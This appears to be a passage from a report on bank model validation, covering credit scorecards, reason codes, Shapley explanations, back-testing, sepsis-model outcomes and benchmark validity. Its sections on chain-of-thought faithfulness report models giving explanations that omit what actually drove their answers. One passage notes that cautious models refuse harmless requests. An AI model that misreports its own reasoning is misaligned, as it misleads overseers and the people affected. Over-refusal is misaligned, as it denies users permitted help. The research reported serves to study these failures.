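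A validator can review most of the worked scorecard's design by reading its three weights, starting with their signs. A missed payment and heavy use of the card limit raise the log-odds of default, and a longer credit history lowers them, as an experienced lender would expect. If the weight on history were positive, the validator would suspect a data error, or another variable that is correlated with history and has absorbed its effect.

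The validator next checks the size of each effect. Going from an unused card to one at its limit multiplies the odds of default by e^2.0, or about 7.4. Ten more years of history cut the odds by 63%. Using 60% of the limit adds 1.2 to the log-odds, the same as a missed payment, and the validator can ask lending staff whether they believe that.

An effect is monotonic if it always runs in the same direction. Every effect in the scorecard is monotonic, because each fact has a single weight. Boosted trees don't guarantee this. If the lender has few past borrowers who used between 30% and 35% of their credit limit, the trees may fit a chance dip in defaults there, and some applicants could then improve their scores by borrowing more. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study for the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess write that some lenders force the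 effects to be monotonic or linear to make the model easier to describe.

The validator also checks what the formula leaves out. The formula has no term for postcode, so an applicant's postcode cannot directly change the score. It also has no term for income, which may be a flaw. If people on low incomes use more of their credit limits, the weight on card use will include part of the effect of income. That weight may then mislead the lender about groups in which income and card use are related differently, such as students.

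This gives the validator reason to expect the scorecard to work on applicants outside the lender's records, but it doesn't prove that it will.

None of a frontier model's billions of weights stands for anything as definite as a missed payment. The effect of each weight depends on thousands of others, and the same weight may help translate French and add up invoices. A validator therefore can't check the weights for a wrong sign or an implausible size. Nor can they show that a variable has been excluded, because an applicant's letter may mention a church, a neighborhood or a pregnancy, and the model processes the whole letter. The bank can instruct the model to ignore these details, but that is a much weaker assurance than a formula with no term for them.

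### Substitutes for a review of theory

When reviewing a model's theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 suggests interpretability measures or benchmarking instead. The guidance does not cover frontier systems, but a bank might reasonably try the same substitutes on them.

Interpretability measures and benchmarking, as substitutes for reading a model's weights, support different conclusions. An interpretability measure might show that a boosted-tree model relies mostly on missed payments and card use. The validator would still have to judge whether that makes sense, as with reading the weights, but from less precise information. Benchmarking shows only whether two models give similar answers on the cases compared. If both learned from loans made during a boom, they could agree closely and both be wrong in a recession. Two frontier models trained on much the same text could also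 share errors that a comparison would miss.

Interpretability researchers also study the inside of language models, for example by probing. They train a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict some fact from the model's intermediate quantities. If the classifier succeeds, those quantities carry information about the fact. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the model's written reasoning. A probe might similarly reveal that a lending system's intermediate quantities encode an applicant's religion, but it wouldn't show that religion affected the recommendation. To test that, researchers have to alter those quantities and see whether the recommendation changes.

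In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used interventions of this kind to trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and computed the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They reported that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

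A validator could use such a trace to expose a bad mechanism, such as a recommendation that depended on the applicant's surname. But the trace covers only one prompt, and the next letter might trigger a different mechanism, whereas a scoring model gives a missed payment the same weight for every applicant. A bank therefore has to base its case for a frontier system mainly on tests of what the system does, and use interpretability to investigate suspicious results.

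### Deriving reason codes

To explain a refusal, a lender has to compare the applicant with someone else. A reference applicant might have no missed payments, use 0.3 of the card limit and have 10 years of history. The scorecard gives this person log-odds of −3.4, a 3% chance of default, while the refused applicant had log-odds of −0.6.

| Fact | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Weight | Gap in log-odds |
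|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of limit used | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Years of history | 4 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 2.8 |

The gaps add up to exactly the difference between the two applicants' scores. The lender would list the missed payment first, then the card use, then the short history.

Card use came first when the reference was zero on every fact, because it added 1.6 to the log-odds, but a different reference can change the order. The official interpretation of Regulation B, in *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accepts two other references: the average for all applicants, and the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum. It also accepts any method that produces substantially similar results.

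Suppose that 90% of the applicants who only just passed had a missed payment, and that on average they used 0.6 of their card limit and had 2.8 years of history. Their average log-odds would be −1.0, which corresponds to the cut-off score of 210. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 0.4 in log-odds for card use and only 0.12 for the missed payment. Length of history is no longer a reason for the refusal, because this applicant's history is longer than their average.

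Both lists are true, because the missed payment separates this applicant from a typical good customer but hardly at all from people who barely qualified for a card.

### The legal duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific, principal reasons or say that the applicant has a right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four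 unlikely to help.

The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender could not base credit decisions on an algorithm too complex for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. Blattner and Spiess note that the circular also reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that only approximate a model. A 2023 circular warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

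The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts them among 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, and argues that lawyers can still use them in litigation. The withdrawal removed the bureau's statements about algorithms but left the duty to give accurate, specific reasons.

Frontier systems don't fit well into the old categories of scoring and judgmental systems. The reasons given for a refusal have to come from the factors scored if the system is a scoring system, and from the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision" if it is judgmental. If a frontier system reads the file and recommends refusal, and a loan officer approves the recommendation in ten seconds, the officer has reviewed very little. A notice that lists only what the officer reviewed would omit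 most of what produced the refusal.

### Shapley values

A lender using boosted trees can't subtract one applicant's points from another's, because the effect of each fact depends on the others. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's joint gain among its members, handle this dependence.

Take the earlier example, in which a missed payment adds 0.2 to the log-odds of someone with a long credit history but 1.5 to those of someone with a short one. Suppose also that a short history without a missed payment adds 0.4. An applicant with both is 1.9 above a reference applicant with neither. To divide the 1.9, start from the reference applicant and change one fact at a time, in every possible order:

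- If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.2 and the short history then adds 1.7.
- If the short history comes first, it adds 0.4 and the missed payment then adds 1.5.

A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. The missed payment gets 0.85 and the short history gets 1.05, which again add up to 1.9. On the logistic scorecard, each fact adds the same amount to the log-odds in any order, so the Shapley values are still 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. In this sense, Shapley values extend the old method to more complicated models.

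Ten facts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a lender's model may use hundreds of facts. Software therefore estimates the values or takes shortcuts. The most popular package is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. An alternative, LIME, runs the complex model on many cases similar to the applicant's, fits a simple model to the results and reads off the simple model's weights.

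### How well the tools worked on credit models

Blattner and Spiess tested such tools on models they built from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. The models were a logistic regression, boosted trees and two neural networks, the larger of which used hundreds of features (inputs such as the balance on one type of loan). They treated 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default exceeded 10% as rejected, and had each tool list four features behind each rejection. This test covered tools from five companies and four open-source tools.

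In one test, they looked for another person who closely matched the rejected applicant on the four named features. If the model accepted this lookalike, something other than those features must have mattered. In another test, they moved each of the four features in the favorable direction where they could, and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. These are the averages for the complex models:

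| | SHAP, largest harmful contributions | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted chance of default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Rejected applicants who then passed | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The best tools clearly found relevant features, while LIME did little better than chance. How a lender used SHAP also mattered. Tools that ranked features by the absolute size of their contribution did worse, probably because this can include features that helped the applicant. On the logistic regression, LIME came closer to SHAP, with 18% of lookalikes accepted against 9%.

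Even good tools gave different results. On the complex models, two tools using the better SHAP ranking shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Grouping similar features, such as different measures of loan balances, raised the average for the complex models to about 2.3. Applicants would not see some of these differences, since a notice usually gives broad reasons rather than individual features.

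These results are encouraging for lenders that use boosted trees, but they only show how the tools rank. Nobody knew the true causes, so Blattner and Spiess couldn't check whether any tool had found them. They also couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns features into the wording of a notice, because the credit bureau had hidden many of the features' names.

A lender can't settle such disagreements simply by picking the most faithful explanation, because measures of faithfulness conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures whether the cited features alone produce the result, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them changes it.

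A model might refuse anyone who has missed a payment or has a card at its limit. If an applicant has done both, an explanation that cites only the missed payment scores well on sufficiency, because the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. The same explanation scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the card. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to guide the choice of measure. They also examined a US bank's proposed method, which ranks possible notices by the average Shapley contribution of the reasons in them. The purpose of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

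### When a true reason is bad advice

Suppose a boosted-tree model's predicted risk rises steeply as card use goes from 30% to 60% of the limit, then falls slightly between 60% and 90%. An applicant at 80% has a higher predicted risk than a reference applicant at 30%, so card use gets a positive Shapley value. Yet cutting the applicant's use to 70% would raise the predicted risk.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of problem. Its theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, as Shapley values are. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the whole difference from the reference. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate effects, it works out each feature's contribution from that feature's own effect.

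Suppose a reviewer uses the contributions to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases. Let the sensitivity be the reviewer's chance of recognizing a rising model, and the specificity their chance of recognizing a falling one, each in the worst case. For model types flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than random guessing. If the reviewer catches 80% of rising models, they can't be sure of recognizing more than 20% of falling ones. The reason is that a complete method has to account for the whole distance to the reference, so what the model does far from the applicant affects the contribution. Linear models escape the theorem.

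Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to check whether the problem in their worst-case theorem arises in real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. LIME did poorly on the FinRegLab models, by contrast. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes around a single case, while a reason code compares the applicant with a reference that may differ greatly from the applicant.

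The theorem is therefore only a small problem for reason codes as Regulation B defines them, but it is a bigger problem for two other uses of Shapley values. A lender shouldn't turn them into advice about what to change, and a validator shouldn't take a value of zero as proof that the model ignores a feature.

Changing a feature and running the model again is a safer way both to review a model's design and to explain its decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a sufficiently smooth model, about 20,000 runs can show whether any of ten features matters. The method would never flag a feature that doesn't matter, and it would catch over 90% of those that do. A lender can run boosted trees 20,000 times cheaply, but doing the same with a frontier system would cost far more. The frontier system may also be reading an applicant's letter, which has no list of ten features to vary.

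The FinRegLab study also shows that the reasons for a rejection can be very different from the changes that would get an applicant accepted. Blattner and Spiess asked companies for changes that would get each rejected applicant accepted within a year. The suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on the logistic regression, with about 8 changes each, and for 36% on the boosted trees, with an average of 62 changes. For about 35% of applicants, none of the features that explained the rejection were among the features to change.

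Correlated features cause further trouble, since improving one usually goes with improving others. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, contributions for single features can't capture some very simple functions, but contributions for groups of features can. Lenders already group related features when they write reason codes, and this result further supports the practice.

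### Whether a language model's stated reasons are true

A lender could in principle calculate Shapley values for the words in an applicant's letter, but it would need a reference letter for comparison, and it isn't clear what that would be. Asking the system why it recommended refusal is much easier. Many frontier systems also write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. Either kind of explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the answer, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition.

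Researchers usually test this by planting a cue in the question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that nobody knows a model's full internal process, so experimenters use a cue that they can show changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question once plainly and once with a note that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the note caused the change.

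Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they gave models biased prompts, such as ones that suggested an answer, and found that the bias changed the answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the amount of detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

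Young then repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A bank can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or to the next version of the same model.

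Young also found, by a keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A lender that bases its notices on the answer alone would use the less truthful text.

These percentages are rough, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates as much as 12.9 points apart. Even a perfect rate wouldn't give a lender enough evidence, because the reasoning could mention the planted hint and leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. For example, a model reasoned its way to the same answer for two questions that contradicted each other. Reasoning models did better but still weren't fully faithful.

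Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. That may be right for a supervisor looking for signs of misconduct, because every problem the reasoning reveals is useful. But a refused applicant gets only one notice, and the law requires it to be accurate.

### Language models that explain another model's decision

Lenders can give a language model the simpler task of explaining a decision that another model made. They can then check the explanation against the other model's Shapley values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a loan refusal. The explanation named the loan's length as the main reason and matched the SHAP values completely. It also included advice to request a term closer to 18 months. SHAP values can't support that advice, for the reasons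 Bilodeau and colleagues give, but the lender can check it by running the credit model again with an 18-month loan.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared two roles for language models in credit risk: passing on a ranking of features from an established method, and working out the ranking themselves. It concludes that they are best suited to presenting rankings that someone can audit. The lender still has to check the text, because fluent writing can make an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns.

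A true reason can also be incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 language models the exact rules behind a set of refusals and asked them to explain each one. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to bar it. A small model cited only the assets. If the family had brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would still have been refused. A lender that made a similar omission could violate Regulation B, which doesn't let lenders leave out a principal reason.

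Arunkumar V found that, among 17,859 explanations that gave one complete and correct reason, 37% cited nothing the person could change to win approval. For the strongest models, 92% to 99% of explanations cited facts that could reverse the decision. Most of the reasoning models fell below 80% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to list every rule that applied helped. AI judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge caught the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

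### Confining the model to extracting facts

As a compromise, a lender could use the frontier system only to read documents and fill in a fixed list of facts, and let an interpretable scorecard make the decision. For example, the system might count the late rent payments in a bank statement, and the scorecard would multiply that number by a weight that anyone can inspect.

Young describes a method that applies the same idea to a language model's reasoning, called Faithful CoT, from Lyu and colleagues. The model only translates a question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer, so the explanation is guaranteed to match how the answer was computed. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules used to make them.

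With this design, the lender's validator can again read the signs and sizes of the model's weights, reason codes can be calculated by subtraction, and details outside the list can't directly change the score. The frontier system's work is also easier to check, because a person can compare each recorded fact with the document it came from.

The system can still record facts wrongly, though. Suppose it records a missed payment by mistake for an applicant who is otherwise the same as the one in the worked example. The correct score is 218, which passes the cut-off of 210, but the error lowers it to 206. The notice will accurately explain the calculation by citing a missed payment, even though the applicant didn't miss one. The applicant can at least recognize the mistake and dispute it. Even a low error rate for each fact can affect many applicants. If the system gets each of ten facts right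 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of applicants will have at least one fact recorded wrongly.

The choice of facts matters as much as their accuracy. The number of late rent payments can be checked against the bank statement. But if a lender adds a rating from 0 to 10 for the credibility of the applicant's explanation, it puts the frontier system's judgment back into the decision, because that rating has no correct answer. Reviewers could easily see how much weight credibility carries, but nobody could explain why a particular applicant was rated 4.

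The lender also gives up some accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that boosted trees predict default better than interpretable models by a margin lenders are unwilling to lose. A lender could recover part of that margin by feeding the extracted facts into boosted trees and using Shapley values for its reasons. It would still lose any information that isn't on the list of facts to extract. If an applicant's letter blames a missed payment on a failure in their employer's payroll system, a scorecard with no field for payroll failures will treat them like everyone else who missed a payment. The lender can instead send unusual letters to a loan officer, who can read the explanation and give a reason for the decision.

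The same approach works for some agents. A bank could limit its payments agent to reading the supplier, amount and order number from each invoice, and have ordinary software pay only when all three match a purchase order. Every refused payment would then have an exact reason. The approach wouldn't work for an agent that negotiates prices with suppliers, because no fixed list of facts determines what the agent should write next.

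## Comparing a model's output with what happened

Outcomes analysis checks whether a model worked by comparing its outputs with what later happened, whereas a design review gives a bank reasons to expect that the model will work. A validator can do outcomes analysis without understanding the model's design, which is a potential advantage for frontier systems. However, it requires outputs that someone can mark as right or wrong and a record of the true outcomes, and many uses of frontier systems provide neither.

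### Back-testing a scorecard

Back-testing is the most demanding kind of outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) describes it as comparing forecasts with outcomes over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The period must also be as long as the forecast covers, so if a scorecard predicts default within a year, the lender has to wait a year to check its predictions.

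Suppose a lender used the worked scorecard to approve 10,000 applicants with scores of 210 or more, then counted the defaults a year later:

| Score | Borrowers | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | 95% range | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210–219 | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 156–204 | 187 |
| 220–229 | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 136–184 | 150 |
| 230–239 | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 99–141 | 168 |
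| 240 and over | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 19–41 | 35 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.9% | 490 | 449–531 | 540 |

The 95% range shows how far chance alone would usually move the count if the predicted rate were correct and borrowers defaulted independently. For n borrowers with default rate p, the standard deviation of the count is √(np(1 − p)). In the third band that is √(4,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 10.8, and the range extends about two standard deviations on either side of 120.

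Three of the bands are well calibrated, but band 3 is not. It had 168 defaults, more than four standard deviations above the predicted number, so the lender should look for a cause. The scorecard may leave out something that matters for these borrowers, or it may combine the facts wrongly. A local recession could also be responsible, since borrowers who lose their jobs together don't default independently.

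The usual measure of rank-ordering is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter scored lower than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here 540 defaulters and 9,460 borrowers who repaid make about 5.11 million pairs. The defaulter is in the lower band in 3.13 million of them, and the two share a band in 1.18 million, so the AUC is (3.13 + 1.18/2)/5.11, or 0.73.

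The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is one reason SR 11-7 (OCC, 2011) calls for a range of tests.

Actuaries use the ratio of actual to expected deaths. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 sixty-year-olds with a predicted death rate of 0.01 and 10,000 seventy-year-olds with a rate of 0.025. It expects 200 + 250 = 450 deaths. If 495 people die, the ratio is 1.10, and the insurer has probably charged too little. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. If 160 of the younger group and 290 of the older group died, the ratio would be 1.00, but the insurer would have overcharged the first group and undercharged the second.

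Developers also test models on a holdout sample, a set of records they don't use to fit the weights. SR 11-7 treats this as an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing. The holdout sample usually comes from the same period as the other records, so it can't show how the model will do when conditions change. For models with long horizons, SR 11-7 also recommends early-warning measures. For a mortgage, these might include missed payments in the first few months.

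Even with a scorecard, the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell from the table whether the cut-off is too strict.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Outcomes analysis can also mislead people about a simple model if they record the wrong outcome. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a logistic regression model meant to warn staff of sepsis early. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

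*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, at the alert threshold examined. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. An early warning could have most helped the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them.

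The two AUCs differ largely because the teams defined the outcome differently. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, the model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

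*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations at other hospitals with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from those patients' other illnesses.

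Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using boosted trees that each hospital system can refit to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, and at those thresholds between 74% and 87% of its alerts were false. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily have missed most of its cases or overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

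The choice of outcome can by itself change a model's measured AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked one set of scores from the second version against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

A model can pass outcomes analysis against its target and still fail at the task it is used for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

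The score did well on the test that a bank would normally apply. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so low costs could mean unmet need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

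In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes outcomes analysis as assessing a model's performance relative to its objectives and business use. The health score failed by that standard because the hospital's objective was to find sick patients. The researchers could show this only because the hospital had recorded illness as well as cost. Evaluators of a frontier system may have no second set of records they could use to detect a bad target.

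### Outputs with no single right answer

A credit memo can't be checked against a recorded outcome the way a default prediction can be checked against whether the borrower repaid. Two good memos about the same borrower can differ in every sentence, so marking one as correct doesn't show that the other is wrong. The same system may also write a different memo each time, because it usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it calculates.

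One response is to measure the whole spread of answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish financial firms BBVA and VidaCaixa, do this in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026). They run the same request many times in fresh sessions, group answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. They then change something in the request and count again.

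For example, a bank might ask a system for a recommendation on the same application 200 times. It might answer "approve" 70% of the time, "refer to an officer" 25% and "refuse" 5%. After the bank rewords the request without changing its meaning, the shares might become 55%, 35% and 10%. To get the total variation distance, the bank adds up the absolute changes and halves the sum:

½ × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15

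The rewording shifted 15% of the answers, which should worry the bank because nothing about the applicant changed. The method also works on systems a bank can reach only through a vendor's interface, since it uses only the answers.

This is a useful form of sensitivity analysis, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A system that recommended approval all 200 times would look stable even if the applicant were certain to default. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that rare answers may never appear in the sample and that the results apply only to the model, request and settings tested. If a person or another AI system groups the answers by meaning, the bank has to check that step too.

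### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender's accounts record which borrowers default, so the lender can compare a credit model's predictions with what happened. But when a chatbot summarizes a customer's complaint and leaves out an important sentence, the bank may never find out. The summary may still read well, and only someone who checks the original will notice the omission. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their outputs.

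When an outcome exists, it may be weak evidence of how well the system worked. If a borrower defaults, the cause could be a poor memo from the system, the loan officer's edits, the interest rate or a divorce. Outcomes are even harder to attribute when the system is an agent, because its own actions change what happens next.

Developers and buyers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark supplies an answer key in place of the missing outcome. A lender can generalize from last year's borrowers because next year's will probably resemble them, but a bank reading a benchmark score has no similar reason to expect the test questions to resemble its own customers' letters.

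### Test questions that end up in training data

Back-testing requires data that the developers did not use to build the model. Buyers of frontier systems usually can't confirm that the test data was unused. Developers collect much of their data from the internet, where benchmark questions and their solutions circulate, so a model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Researchers call this contamination.

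SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software, was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Memorized solutions raise a benchmark score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Suppose a system can solve 60% of new problems but has memorized the solutions to 100 of a benchmark's 500. It solves those 100 and 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. If faulty tests then reject a tenth of its correct solutions, the score falls to about 61%. This is close to the system's true rate of 60%, but only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel. They may not cancel for the next system,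 which may have memorized more solutions or run into different faulty tests.

A bank can reduce contamination by writing its own questions and keeping them private, though it then needs people to write the answers. It can also use what SR 26-2 calls out-of-time testing, by choosing events that happened after the developer finished collecting data. This works less well for an agent with web search, which may look up what happened. Predictions about events that haven't happened yet are safest, because nobody can leak the answer.

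### Scores that depend on the test setup

A scorecard gives the same score no matter how a clerk lays out the application form, but a frontier system's result can change with the wording of the request, the tools available and the number of attempts.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher score shows what the model can do with suitable support, while the lower one is fairer for comparing it with other models tested the same way. Neither score predicts how well the model would work with a bank's own instructions and tools, so the bank has to test the system it will use.

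The setup can also change which model looks best. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared their rankings with those from HELM, another large project that had used some of the same benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. The lower figure is probably due to HELM including worked examples in its prompts, which Desai and colleagues did not. Those four benchmarks let models answer freely but required an exact match, so a correct answer could lose the point for its formatting.

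### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark can be uncontaminated and carefully run but still measure something other than what its name suggests. Social scientists would say that such a benchmark lacks construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine construct validity.

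Comparing benchmarks with each other can help show whether they measure the abilities they are meant to. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that when both conditions hold, people have better grounds for predicting how a model will do on new, related tasks. A bank wants benchmark scores so that it can make such predictions.

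Desai and colleagues made this comparison for the 48 benchmarks that remained after they dropped those with little variation or formatting problems. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed with each other, but tests of different capabilities often agreed just as well, so they may largely reflect one general ability. Many safety benchmarks presented as measures of the same thing agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

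How closely two benchmarks agreed depended more on whether they were scored the same way than on whether they tested the same concept. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared scoring format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether another language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept made no positive difference. If a bank sees a system do well on several safety tests, it may therefore be partly because one kind of AI grader gave its answers high scores.

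The BBQ benchmark for social bias shows how a score can fail to match what it is meant to measure. One question describes a man and a woman going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both errors the same way. Models' rankings on that score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet the BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

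Two benchmarks can disagree without either being faulty, because safety has many parts. A model may refuse to help with weapons but give away private information. Some benchmarks also passed the check. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked models in roughly the opposite order to tests of whether they answer harmless ones, as their designers would expect if cautious models also refuse harmless requests. A bank should read a benchmark's questions and scoring rule before relying on its name.

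### The arithmetic of rare harm

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate matters. Testing gives surprisingly little information about them. Suppose a bank runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

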